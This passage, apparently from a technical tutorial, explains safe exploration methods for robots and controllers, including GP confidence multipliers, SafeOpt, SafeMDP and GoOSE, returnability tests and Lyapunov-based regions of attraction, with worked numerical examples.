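With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value then lies within βσ(x) of the prediction at every input and after every trial, even if the agent chooses inputs based on earlier readings. A model with this property is called well-calibrated.

The first part of β accounts for the agent having seen the function at only a few inputs. Even with exact readings, the true value elsewhere can differ from the prediction by up to Bσ(x). The second part accounts for measurement errors, whose typical size is described by R. The proof requires these errors to be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Errors that average zero and never exceed R in magnitude also meet this requirement.

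The remaining symbol, γ, is the maximum information gain. It measures how much the agent's readings so far could have reduced its uncertainty about f if it had chosen the most informative inputs. For t readings,

γ = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum is over all choices of t inputs. With λ = 0.01, one reading gives ½ ln 101, or about 2.3. A second reading far away raises the total to 4.6. If the second input is only 0.5 away, the total is 3.9 for ℓ = 1 and 3.3 for ℓ = 2, because under the smoother kernel the first reading has already revealed more about the second. As t grows, γ grows roughly as (ln t)ᵈ⁺¹ for the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, but for Matérn kernels the known limits grow as a power of t. An agent on a rougher function therefore needs a larger multiplier.

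The formula also has a condition on λ. Chowdhury and Gopalan set it to 1 + 2/T, where T is the total number of trials. Fiedler and colleagues require λ to be above 1, but allow it to equal 1 for kernels such as the squared-exponential. The designer can choose λ, which does not have to equal the true noise variance. A choice of λ that makes β small does not necessarily make the agent less cautious. With λ = 1, B = 1.5, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the example's β would be only 1.79, but the model would give the reading so little weight that even at x = 0, where the agent has just read 1, the prediction would be 0.5 and the lower bound −0.77.

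A second version of the bound works for any positive λ and uses only the inputs that the agent has actually tried:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

The result goes back to a thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler proof of the inequality behind it. A computer can evaluate the determinant directly, so there is no need to calculate the maximum information gain.

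In the example, K is the single number 1, so the determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. If the noise has R = 0.1, then R/√λ = 1. With B = 1.5 and δ = 0.05,

β = 1.5 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 20) ≈ 4.76.

The lower bound at x = 0.5 is now −1.40 for ℓ = 1 and −0.30 for ℓ = 2, so the agent does not go there under either kernel. Most of the multiplier β comes from noise. If the reading were exact, β would equal B and the lower bounds would be 0.18 and 0.60, so the agent could take the step under either kernel.

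In their paper on SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues omit the square root on the determinant in one statement of the formula. Their next line of algebra includes it, as does the theorem that Whitehouse and colleagues prove. Without the root, β would be 5.40, which is safe but needlessly cautious.

Omitting a factor of 1/√λ is more dangerous. The version that Fiedler and colleagues published in 2021 lacks this factor, which is harmless when λ is at least 1, but in this example that version would give a β of 1.76. With normally distributed noise, the interval at x = 0 would then miss the true value about 8% of the time after a single reading, although δ allows only 5% for all inputs and all trials together. Checking which values of λ a formula covers before copying it can prevent this error.

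The correct multiplier is still far smaller than the one in the original analysis of SafeOpt, which contains a factor of 300 and would exceed 100 in this example. An agent with such wide intervals would learn almost nothing, which helps to explain why programmers replaced the formula with a multiplier of 2 or 3. The determinant version removes much of the reason to do so, since Fiedler and colleagues find that its intervals are often not much wider than those from common rules of thumb. There may be little room for further improvement, since a proof by Tor Lattimore, cited by Whitehouse and colleagues, shows that in general no inequality of this kind can depend less strongly on the information gain.

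### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt combines a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant L and the GP's intervals. In its original form, the safety function is also the function that the agent wants to maximise. Before each trial, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every input and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that input. The lower limit l(x) can therefore only rise, and the upper limit u(x) can only fall.
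2. It certifies an input x′ if some input x in its safe set satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. It lists the expanders. These are safe inputs x for which u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some uncertified x′, so a good enough result at x could allow the agent to certify x′.
4. It lists the maximisers, the safe inputs that might be the best. Their upper limits are at least as high as the highest lower limit in the safe set.
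5. It tries whichever expander or maximiser has the widest interval.

Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with L = 1 and h = 0, and the agent has certified the first three:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | maximiser |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 | both |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | expander |

Input 0 cannot help the agent certify 0.75, because even its upper limit is below the distance of 0.75 between them. Input 0.5 cannot be the best, because its upper limit is below 0.60. The agent tries 0.25, which has the widest interval. If this raises the lower limit there to 0.55, the agent can certify every input up to 0.80, so it adds 0.75 to its safe set.

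The Lipschitz rule can certify inputs that the GP's intervals cannot. After the single reading at x = 0 in the earlier example, the lower limit at that point is 0.52. If ℓ = 2, the norm bound B = 1.5 implies L = 0.75, so every input within 0.69 of x = 0 must be safe, including 0.5. The GP's interval at 0.5 was too wide to certify that input because it multiplies the large uncertainty there by β. The Lipschitz rule uses β only at x = 0, where the uncertainty is small. With ℓ = 1, L is 1.5 and the agent can go only as far as 0.34.

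Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never tries an unsafe input and eventually finds an input whose value is within ε of the best it could safely reach. An input is safely reachable if an agent that can learn each value only to within ε could reach it by applying the Lipschitz rule repeatedly from the seed. The proof requires more trials when more inputs are reachable, and at least four times as many when ε is halved. The guarantee assumes that the seed is safe, that L and B are high enough and that the noise has a known hard limit. Replacing their multiplier with Chowdhury and Gopalan's relaxes the last condition to sub-Gaussian noise.

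Performance and safety often differ in robotics. A controller with high gains may follow a path closely on average but overshoot and require more from the motors than they can deliver. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended SafeOpt to several safety functions, separate from performance, and used it to tune a quadrotor's controller. The agent may try a setting only if it is safe according to all of these functions. A GP can also model correlations between the functions, so that measuring one helps to predict another.

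Some later versions drop L and certify an input whenever the GP's lower bound is above the threshold. The designer then supplies one less number, but safety depends entirely on the kernel, B and R. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the GP's predictions. It chooses the safe inputs that would be most informative, so the designer does not have to divide the inputs into a grid.

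### A fixed function or a random draw

From the norm bound onward, this section has treated the safety function as fixed but unknown. Lederer and colleagues instead assume that it is a random draw from the GP. They object that the constants in the usual bounds are very hard to calculate, and that the bounds cover fewer functions as the kernel gets smoother. With the squared-exponential kernel, draws from the GP can come close to any continuous function, while the RKHS contains only analytic ones.

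Their proof places a grid over the inputs. At each grid point, the error has a known normal distribution, so the chance of a large error at any of M points is at most M times the chance at one. This gives a multiplier of

√(2 ln(M/δ)),

which contains neither B nor γ. To cover the inputs between grid points, they add an allowance based on how fast the true function, the prediction and the standard deviation can change. A finer grid makes the allowance smaller and barely affects the multiplier. For inputs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, a spacing of 0.001 gives a multiplier of about 4.45, and a spacing ten times finer gives 4.94. After one reading, the agent in the example would still refuse to try 0.5 with either length scale.

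The allowance requires a Lipschitz constant for the true function. Lederer and colleagues suggest taking it from a simplified physical model or calculating it from the kernel. A GP also assigns probabilities to the function's slopes, so the designer can use the kernel to find a constant that holds with, say, 99% probability. This avoids a separate assumption, but the constant is then only as reliable as the kernel.

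The two approaches also give different guarantees. With a norm bound, the failure probability is at most δ for every function that satisfies the bound. If the function is instead assumed to be a random draw from the prior, δ only bounds the average failure probability over such draws, so an unusual function could lead to failure in almost every run. Neither assumption is a special case of the other, because a draw from a squared-exponential GP almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm.

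Assuming that the safety function is a random draw from the prior seems most reasonable for a company that has many similar machines and evidence of how their safety functions vary. For a single rover, nobody can check whether its terrain is a typical draw, so a norm bound gives the stronger guarantee, provided that B is correct. The theorem by Lederer and colleagues also covers only a single data set and assumes normally distributed noise. An agent that updates its model after every trial would have to divide δ among the updates, which widens its intervals.

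### What the stronger assumption buys

A norm bound for the squared-exponential kernel implies a Lipschitz constant, but many functions with the same Lipschitz constant have a much larger norm or no finite norm. The norm bound is therefore the stronger assumption, but it lets the agent draw more conclusions from the same data.

Suppose the agent has exact readings of 0.5 at x = 0 and x = 1, with ℓ = 1 and B = 1.5. These values of ℓ and B imply a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, which alone would allow the function to fall to 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 at the midpoint. The GP predicts 0.55 there with a standard deviation of 0.17, so its lower bound is 0.55 − 1.5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.29. A function that matched both readings and fell to −0.25 between them would need a norm above 1.5, so the agent can cross the gap without measuring inside it.

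Wabersich and Zeilinger (2017), in *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control*, find the same difference when looking for a region in which a controller can keep a system safe. Their first method assumes only that the unknown part of the dynamics is Lipschitz continuous. It needs data close to every state in the region, so the region can hardly extend beyond the data, which leaves almost no room for exploration. In a simulated convoy of five vehicles, they used data dense enough that every relevant state was within 0.013 of an observation.

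Their second method adds a GP prior and does not need dense data. In a simulated system with two state variables, it started with data from a square 0.4 wide, although the state limits allowed one 8 wide. The safe region grew as the agent collected more data and settled after about 2.5 seconds. They used three standard deviations, which gives a 99.73% probability at each state separately, not for all states together.

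The GP extends further beyond the data because its kernel assumes that the system behaves similarly outside the small square, which no data from inside the square could confirm. A Lipschitz constant also requires an assumption about places the agent has not been, but a weaker one that is easier to defend. If measurements are easy to collect, the designer may do better to gather dense data and assume less. A GP is more useful when trials are hard to run or there are too many inputs to cover.

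### Modelling the dynamics instead of a safety score

A designer can also use a GP to predict the next state. A run of 100 steps gives the agent 100 observations of the dynamics, but usually only one safety score. The dynamics model also remains useful if someone moves an obstacle, because the obstacle affects which states are safe but not how the robot moves.

A state has several coordinates, such as position and velocity, but a standard GP predicts a single number, so Vignola and colleagues use a separate GP for each coordinate, with the current state and action as inputs. They replace ln(1/δ) in the multiplier with ln(m/δ), where m is the number of coordinates, because all the intervals must be correct together. With four coordinates and δ = 0.05, this term rises only from 3.0 to 4.4. They also set λ to the true noise variance, which makes R/√λ equal to 1. The noise then affects the multiplier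 only through the information gain γ, which is larger when the measurements are more precise.

The prior mean matters more when the GP models dynamics than when it models a safety score. For example, a robot's motors might change its speed v by 0.1u metres per second at each step, where u is the commanded acceleration. On firm ground, the next speed is v + 0.1u, but wheel slip on sand changes it by an unknown amount. With a prior mean of zero, the GP has to learn the basic physics as well as the slip. For commands unlike any the robot has tried, the GP's predicted next speed returns to zero, which means it predicts that the robot will stop.

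If the designer uses v + 0.1u as the prior mean, the GP only has to learn the slip, and its predictions for unfamiliar commands return to the physical model. The norm bound B can also be much smaller, because it applies only to the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean. With a unit-variance kernel and speeds of up to 2 metres per second, a zero prior mean would require a B of at least 2. If slip never changes the speed by more than 0.05 metres per second in a step, B could be as low as 0.05, though slip that varies sharply with speed would need a larger value.

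Wabersich and Zeilinger use known physics in a similar way. They assume a known linear model, including the effect of the controls, and give each component of the unknown remainder its own GP. Vignola and colleagues let the prior mean come from a simulator or old data, and B represents the largest mismatch they expect.

A GP for the dynamics gives a range for each coordinate of the next state, so to judge whether an action is safe, the agent has to check every state within those ranges. At the following step, it does not know exactly where it will be, so it has to allow for the widest ranges among all the states it might have reached. Errors can build up over a run, as they do with a Lipschitz bound on the dynamics.

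## Ensuring the agent can return: known transitions, unknown hazards

A rover on firm ground can predict almost exactly where each move will take it, so errors in its model of the dynamics hardly matter, but it can still get trapped. SafeOpt can drop a controller setting when a run ends, whereas a rover that drives onto a safe ledge has to get off it again. A Lipschitz bound or a GP shows only that the ledge is safe. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) uses the term "safe island" for a safe place that the agent can't safely leave. An agent stuck on one breaks no constraint, but it can never reach anything better.

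### A corridor with a ledge

Turchetta and colleagues let a rover enter a new cell s only if the cell passes three tests. Let S be the set of cells that the rover may already visit.

- The cell must be safe. Some cell s′ in S has to satisfy g(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, which is the Lipschitz rule with an allowance ε for imperfect knowledge of g(s′).
- The rover must be able to reach it. The reachability operator R_reach(S) gives S together with every cell that is one move away from it.
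- The rover must be able to get back. The returnability operator R_ret(C, S) gives S together with every cell in C from which one move leads into S, where C is the set of cells certified as safe. Applying this operator repeatedly finds every cell with a path back to S, of any length, through certified cells.

Suppose five cells lie in a row. A rover can drive both ways between neighbours, except that it cannot climb back from cell 4 to cell 3 after dropping down. Its seed is cells 1 and 2, the threshold is 0 and L is 0.2 per cell. The table also shows what changes if a ramp leads from cell 5 up to cell 3.

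| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest lower limit on g | 0.45 at cell 2 | 0.30 at cell 3 | 0.42 at cell 3 |
| Certified as safe | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Reachable in one move | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Able to return, no ramp | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Able to return, with ramp | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| Rover may enter, no ramp | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Rover may enter, with ramp | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–4 |

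In round 2, the rover knows that cell 4 is safe and could drive there in one move. It stays away because the only exit leads to cell 5, which it has not certified. Another reading at cell 3 raises the lower limit there to 0.42, just enough to certify cell 5. If there is a ramp, the returnability operator adds cell 5 the first time the rover applies it and cell 4 the second time, so the rover may now drop to cell 4. Without a ramp, it could drive back and forth between cells 4 and 5 but never return, so no further data will let it go there.

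Certifying the way back can require a larger margin than certifying the destination alone. A lower limit of 0.2 at cell 3 would be enough to certify cell 4, but the rover needs 0.4 because it must certify the whole route home before it drops. If the route ran through one more cell below the ledge, the rover would need 0.6.

### SafeMDP and GoOSE

Turchetta and colleagues built these tests into SafeMDP, an algorithm that assumes a finite set of states and known, deterministic transitions. The seed must contain a safe path between any two of its states, though a single state where the agent can stay put is enough. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP also needs a known Lipschitz constant L, an RKHS norm bound and a hard limit on measurement errors.

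In each round, the rover certifies cells the way SafeOpt does, then removes those it cannot reach in one move or cannot return from. Among the remaining expanders, where a good enough reading could certify a new cell, it picks the one with the widest interval. It drives there by the shortest safe route and takes a reading.

The rover stops when there are no expanders left or it knows the safety of all of them to within ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never visits an unsafe cell, and it eventually finds every cell that an agent with ε-accurate knowledge could safely reach and return from.

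The proof limits the number of readings but not the distance driven, and the most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the map. The limit also grows with the number of reachable cells. Halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells, so the limit at least quadruples for the same terrain. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* removes this dependence by working in continuous space, with a known model of how a car moves. Its algorithm plans a route to each measurement and back to a region known to be safe. The car may take its next reading anywhere safe where the interval is at least ε wide, so it does not have to cross the map to the most uncertain place.

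Turchetta and colleagues simulated SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into 1-metre cells. A move's safety depended on the change in height between neighbouring cells, and therefore on the move's direction, so they treated each move as an extra state that the rover passes through. A climb steeper than 25° counted as unsafe, leaving a margin below the rover's real limit of 30°, but every descent counted as safe. As with the ledge in the corridor, the rover could therefore safely descend a crater wall that it could not safely climb, and only the returnability test kept it from driving in. In 525 rounds, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders was also safe, but explored only a small part of that area in the same number of rounds.

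The rover used looser error bounds than the proof requires, certified moves directly from its GP intervals, and used L only to find expanders. The researchers had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration, and settled on a length scale of 14.5 metres. The result is therefore good evidence that the return test works, but weaker evidence that engineers could have chosen a suitable kernel for terrain they had never seen.

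SafeMDP explores everything it safely can, even if the rover only has to reach one rock. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), avoid this waste with an add-on called GoOSE. Another algorithm, which need not account for safety, proposes a destination from the optimistic safe set. If the destination is not yet certified, GoOSE takes readings only where they could help to certify a way there. If none can be certified, the other algorithm proposes another destination. In 64 tasks on maps of 16 Martian sites, GoOSE typically needed 30% as many readings as SafeMDP to find a first safe path. Its worst-case limit is no better than SafeMDP's, since a task may require exploring everything. The researchers fitted the kernel for each site to 1,000 random measurements from its map, so a real rover would need a similar survey before it arrived.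 They suggest that the measurements could come from satellite images.

### Averaging nearby readings

GP calculations become slow as data accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. In September 2026, Murali and colleagues published CoLSafe-MDP, which keeps the tests for reachability and returnability but replaces the GP with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This is a weighted average of nearby readings yᵢ, taken at cells sᵢ:

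ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ).

The weight K is zero for readings further away than a distance λ, called the bandwidth. In their experiments, all readings within λ had equal weight. With N such readings, the error is at most

Lλ + σ · (√(1 + N) / N) · √(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + N) / δ)),

where σ describes the size of the noise and |S| is the number of cells. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for all cells and all times together. The designer has to supply L but not an RKHS norm bound.

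The rover keeps running totals for each cell, and a new reading changes only the totals for cells within λ. An update therefore takes no longer after 10,000 readings than after 10.

The term Lλ is a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose safety falls by 0.08 per cell towards a steep slope, and the rover estimates the safety of one cell from readings taken in the cell before it. Every reading is about 0.08 too high, and so is their average. Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05 on a grid of 400 cells, which gives these error bounds:

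| Readings within λ | Error bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 |

The bound never falls below 0.08. To certify a neighbouring cell, the rover must also subtract L times the distance, another 0.08. Its estimate therefore has to exceed the threshold by more than 0.16, however many readings it has.

The bias also weakens the performance guarantee. Murali and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy, where b is a target error that must be larger than Lλ. They used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so this bound is more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 100.

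A smaller λ reduces the bias but leaves fewer readings to average for each cell. On a grid, the designer could remove the bias by making λ so small that only readings from the cell itself count. The rover would then have to measure each cell repeatedly to average out the noise.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a GP-based algorithm from 2020 that first explores safely and then maximises reward. On randomly generated 20-by-20 grids, both found similarly good rewards without violations. CoLSafe-MDP needed more rounds, but its computing time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 rounds, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. On the 40-by-40 map of Mars, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and a mean reward of 0.98, while SNO-MDP had one violation and a mean reward of 0.57.

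The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 cells on the Mars map and SNO-MDP 674. The map has 1,600 cells, so the higher number cannot be a count of distinct safe cells. SNO-MDP stopped expanding its safe set early by design, once its best plan led into cells it had already certified, so a smaller safe set is not necessarily a failure.

The choice of L is a more serious concern. Murali and colleagues used the same settings on Mars as on the artificial grid, including L = 0.08. If distance is measured in cells, this L implies that a flat cell is always at least seven cells from a slope of 29°. They do not derive this value from the terrain, which lies in a zone of impact craters. As with the test car, the lack of violations does not show that the assumption was true.

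### When the effects of moves are unknown

Everything so far assumes the agent knows where each move leads. A certified route home is of little use if the rover's wheels slip on sand and it cannot follow the route.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), drop this assumption and rely on a Lipschitz bound on the transitions, like the one that Yang and colleagues use. If the agent has seen action a′ take it from state s′ to some outcome, then action a in state s must lead to within

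Lₛ · d(s, s′) + Lₐ · d(a, a′)

of that outcome. Here Lₛ limits the effect of a change in state and Lₐ the effect of a change in action. A state joins the safe set if, for some action, every outcome that fits the observations is already in the set. There is no separate safety function, because a state counts as safe if the agent can be sure of getting back to the seed.

One of their simulations has a robot jumping along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, then gets muddier until the robot cannot move at all at 9 or −9. The constants are Lₛ = 3 and Lₐ = 1, and the seed is the firm ground. A jump of −3 is known to take the robot from 3 to 0. From 3.5, the same jump must land within 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of 0, which is still firm ground, so 3.5 is safe. This argument works up to 4. Repeating it with the larger safe set extends the set towards 4.5 before the robot has touched any mud. To go further,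 the robot has to jump from muddy ground and observe where it lands.

The robot never got stuck in this simulation, while one that jumped at random got stuck after a few jumps. The guarantee holds with certainty, but only if the agent observes every outcome exactly and the transitions are not random. Bıyık and colleagues tested it only with a single state variable, and they concede that the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Like any Lipschitz bound, theirs also suits terrain that changes gradually, such as mud, better than terrain that changes abruptly, such as a cliff.

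### Moves with random outcomes

If moves can slip at random, a route back does not guarantee that the rover can return. Suppose the corridor has no ramp, and any move the rover makes in cell 3 has a 5% chance of sending it over the ledge into cell 4. Cell 3 is safe and has a route back, but the rover should not enter it, because it might slip over the ledge when it tries to leave. If the seed is cell 1 alone and every move made in cell 2 might slide the rover into cell 3, the rover must avoid cell 2 as well.

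*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this kind of check. The algorithm keeps a state only if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the known safe set and no chance of taking it outside the certified states. It then removes any state from which a slip could lead to a state that has already failed the test, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. From every remaining state, the agent can return with probability 1, although the number of moves can't be known in advance. The agent may move to a new state only if every state it might land in passes the same test.

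The experiments compared the new method with a version of GoOSE that ignored randomness when deciding which states were safe. In 80 runs on simulated maps, each move had only a 35% chance of going where the robot intended. This version of GoOSE entered an unsafe state in 65% of runs, while the new method always reached its goal safely.

For continuous states with normally distributed slips, the violation rate fell from 49.8% to 6.8%. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations to poorly chosen GP parameters. In this version they also dropped the requirement that the agent be able to return, because tracking complicated sets of continuous states takes too much computation. The requirement could not have held exactly anyway, because normally distributed slips can be of any length, so the robot is never certain to stay within a bounded region.

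The designer still has to know how likely each outcome is. Shinde and colleagues suggest assuming more randomness than there is. In one simulation, a robot arm had to push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping any too far. When they assumed slightly more random movement, the violation rate fell from 3.6% to zero, but the arm reached its goal in 76% of trials instead of 82%.

Roderick and colleagues let the transition probabilities be unknown as well, but the designer must supply analogies between situations. In their example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The designer tells the agent which positions on the two ropes correspond and bounds how much the probabilities of corresponding outcomes can differ. The agent can then learn about the high rope from the low one, however far apart they are.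 It also needs an initial safe set within which it can travel freely.

Their limit on learning time depends on the smallest non-zero probability of any outcome, since a rare accident may take many trials to show up. The designer has to supply the analogy. If wind affects only the high rope, practice on the low one will not reveal it.

### Learning what danger looks like

Distance predicts safety poorly where the ground changes abruptly. A boulder can make one cell impassable while the next is flat, but a camera image usually shows the difference.

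Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, predict safety from what the agent's sensors observe. Each state s has a list of d features, φ(s), which for a rover might describe the roughness and colour of the ground. The agent can observe the features of any state within sensor range, but it can measure safety only where it stands. The method assumes that

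g(s) = μ(φ(s) · θ),

where μ is a known increasing function and θ is an unknown list of weights. The agent estimates θ from the places it has visited and uses it to predict the safety of places it can see. The prediction is most certain for places that look like ones it has already measured, even if they are far away. The model can even predict a sudden drop in safety between neighbouring cells, as long as the two cells look different. Reachability and returnability still apply, and the transitions must be known.

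In a 25-by-25 grid with five features, the agent could see a 7-by-7 block of cells ahead of it and took no unsafe actions. An agent that learned the same kind of model but ignored safety averaged 3.4 unsafe actions. In a second simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards, using its distances from the hazards as features. It took no unsafe actions in 200 runs, while three deep-learning methods designed to respect safety constraints all made mistakes during training.

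The agents started with safety readings and their corresponding features, 10 in the grid and 40 in the second simulation. The proof may require many more. When μ is the logistic function, as in the second simulation, the proof's condition implies at least 1,700 starting readings for five features, noise of size 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This number falls with the square of the noise, so 40 could be enough if the readings are very precise. The designer has to collect these readings safely or provide a seed large and varied enough for the agent to collect them itself.

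The features also have to capture whatever makes a place dangerous. If the rover's sensors cannot distinguish loose sand from firm ground, the model predicts the same safety for both, and readings taken only on firm ground cannot reveal the mistake.

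## Learning unknown dynamics inside a stabilised region

A rover can park on a certified cell and wait, so it needs only a safe path home. A motor balancing a pole has to keep correcting, and its engineers cannot plan a path in advance if they do not know exactly how the pole responds. The motor relies instead on a policy that returns the pole to upright from any state in the policy's region of attraction. Inside that region, an agent can try an unfamiliar action and then hand control back to the policy.

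Engineers rarely know where the stabilised region ends. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate a region that lies inside the true one with high probability, and how to enlarge it as data come in.

### A number that has to keep falling

A pole leaning by 5° may be swinging back up or falling fast, so its angle alone is not enough to predict whether it will fall. Control engineers therefore combine angle and speed into a single number, using a Lyapunov function v that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

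If the policy lowers v in a single step from every state where v is at most c, except the target itself, then those states form a region of attraction. The system cannot leave the region, because v would have to rise above c, and if the dynamics are continuous, it eventually settles at the target. The condition must hold throughout the region because otherwise a step that lowers v could lead to a state from which v rises.

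Let x be a system's deviation from its target at 0, and let the next state be x′ = 1.5x + a, where the action a can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4. Without control, the deviation grows by half at every step. The policy sets a = −x, clipped to these limits, which halves any deviation of up to 0.4. A deviation of 0.6 shrinks only to 0.5, one of 0.8 stays the same, and anything larger grows. With v(x) = x², v decreases from every nonzero state with |x| < 0.8, so the region of attraction is |x| < 0.8.

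### What the designer supplies

An agent with the exact formula could work this out before it moved. Berkenkamp's group assumes that the designer knows only part of it. The next state is f(x, a) = m(x, a) + e(x, a), where m is a prior model and e is its unknown error. The designer has to provide:

| Prior knowledge | Possible source |
|---|---|
| The prior model m | Simplified physics |
| A Lipschitz constant L_f for the dynamics | Physics, or the kernel and norm bound for e |
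| A Lipschitz constant L_π for the policies | The designer's choice of which policies to allow |
| A well-calibrated model of e | A GP with a suitable kernel, norm bound and noise level |
| A Lyapunov function v with Lipschitz constant L_v | The system's energy, or a policy's total future cost |
| A policy that is stable in a known set around the target | The prior model, which is usually most accurate there |

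The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the system has no random disturbances, although measurements of the next state may be noisy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a policy's total future cost as v in their experiments. Without discounting, v falls at each step if every state other than the target has a positive cost, because less cost remains. With discounting, v can rise. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a remaining total of 10 and a cost of 0.5 for the next step, the total after that step is (10 − 0.5)/0.9, or about 10.6. The agent therefore has to check that v falls. A poorly chosen v fails this check in more places, which makes the certified region smaller but not unsafe.

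### Checking the decrease on a grid

The GP predicts the next state to within βσ, where β comes from the norm bound and the noise. The value of v at the next state is therefore at most

u(x) = v(predicted next state) + L_v · βσ.

If u(x) is below v(x) throughout a level set, the policy is safe there. No computer can test infinitely many states one by one, so the agent tests a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, it demands a larger decrease at each grid point:

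u(x) < v(x) − L_Δv · τ, where L_Δv = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v.

The formula comes from tracing how a small change in the state affects v. If the state changes by τ, the policy's action changes by at most L_π · τ, so state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v · L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The last L_v in the formula accounts for the change in v at the current state.

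In the example, L_v = 2 for states between −1 and 1, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 1, so L_Δv = 2 × 1.5 × 2 + 2 = 8. The required decrease on a grid with τ = 0.01 is therefore 0.08. The next table shows where the policy would pass the decrease test if the agent knew the dynamics exactly, and how many cells a regular grid needs when each state variable runs from −1 to 1. Distance is the sum of the changes in all the variables, so the cells must also be narrower when there are more variables.

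| τ | Decrease demanded | Deviations that pass | Cells, 1 variable | Cells, 2 variables | Cells, 4 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | none | 10 | 400 | 2.6 million |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 to 0.68 | 100 | 40,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.10 to 0.79 | 1,000 | 4 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |

A pole on a fixed pivot has two state variables, its angle and its speed. Putting the pivot on a moving cart adds two more, and the grid with τ = 0.01 grows from 40,000 cells to 26 billion. Berkenkamp's group acknowledges this problem and suggests refining the grid only where necessary. The agent does have time for the calculation, since it can keep running its last certified policy indefinitely.

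A policy that reacts sharply to changes in the state also needs a finer grid. If L_π were 10, L_Δv would be 35, and the grid would need more than four times the resolution in every direction. The designer can limit L_π directly, because the policy is the only part of the system that the designer chooses.

Uncertainty about the dynamics further reduces the available decrease. With τ = 0.01 and an error bound βσ of 0.03 everywhere, no state in the example passes. If data reduce the bound to 0.01, states with deviations from 0.37 to 0.63 pass.

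### The gap around the target

Even with exact dynamics and the finest grid in the table, the check fails within 0.10 of the target, because v cannot fall by 0.008 from a state where it is already below 0.008. The same problem arises for any v and any grid spacing, because v is zero at the target.

Berkenkamp and colleagues deal with this by assuming the required decrease on the initial safe set instead of checking it. For every state x in that set, their algorithm starts with v(x) − L_Δv · τ as the upper limit on the next value of v. This assumption cannot literally hold near the target, where the limit would be negative. They explain in their appendix that they include the initial set so that a safe policy can qualify even if it fails the stricter test. Safety near the target therefore depends on the designer knowing separately that the initial policy is stable there.

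The initial set has to be large enough to fill the gap. With τ = 0.01 and an error bound of 0.01, the designer in the example must already know that the initial policy is safe at every deviation up to about 0.37, nearly half the width of the true region of attraction. A finer grid reduces what the designer has to know but requires more computation. This assurance also covers only the initial policy's actions. A learned policy that acts differently near the target needs a separate safety argument there, such as an analysis of the system's linear approximation.

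### Experiments that may move away from the target

A policy must lower v at every step, but a single experimental action only has to lead to a state inside the certified region, because the policy takes over afterwards.

Suppose the agent has certified deviations from the target of up to 0.63, and the system is now at 0.5. The policy would choose −0.4 and bring the system to 0.35. The agent could instead try −0.15, an unfamiliar action that should take the system to 0.60. This is further from the target than before, but if the prediction error is at most 0.01, the deviation will be at most 0.61, which is within the certified limit, so the agent may take the action. If the error bound were 0.04, the system might reach 0.64, and the agent would have to choose a different action.

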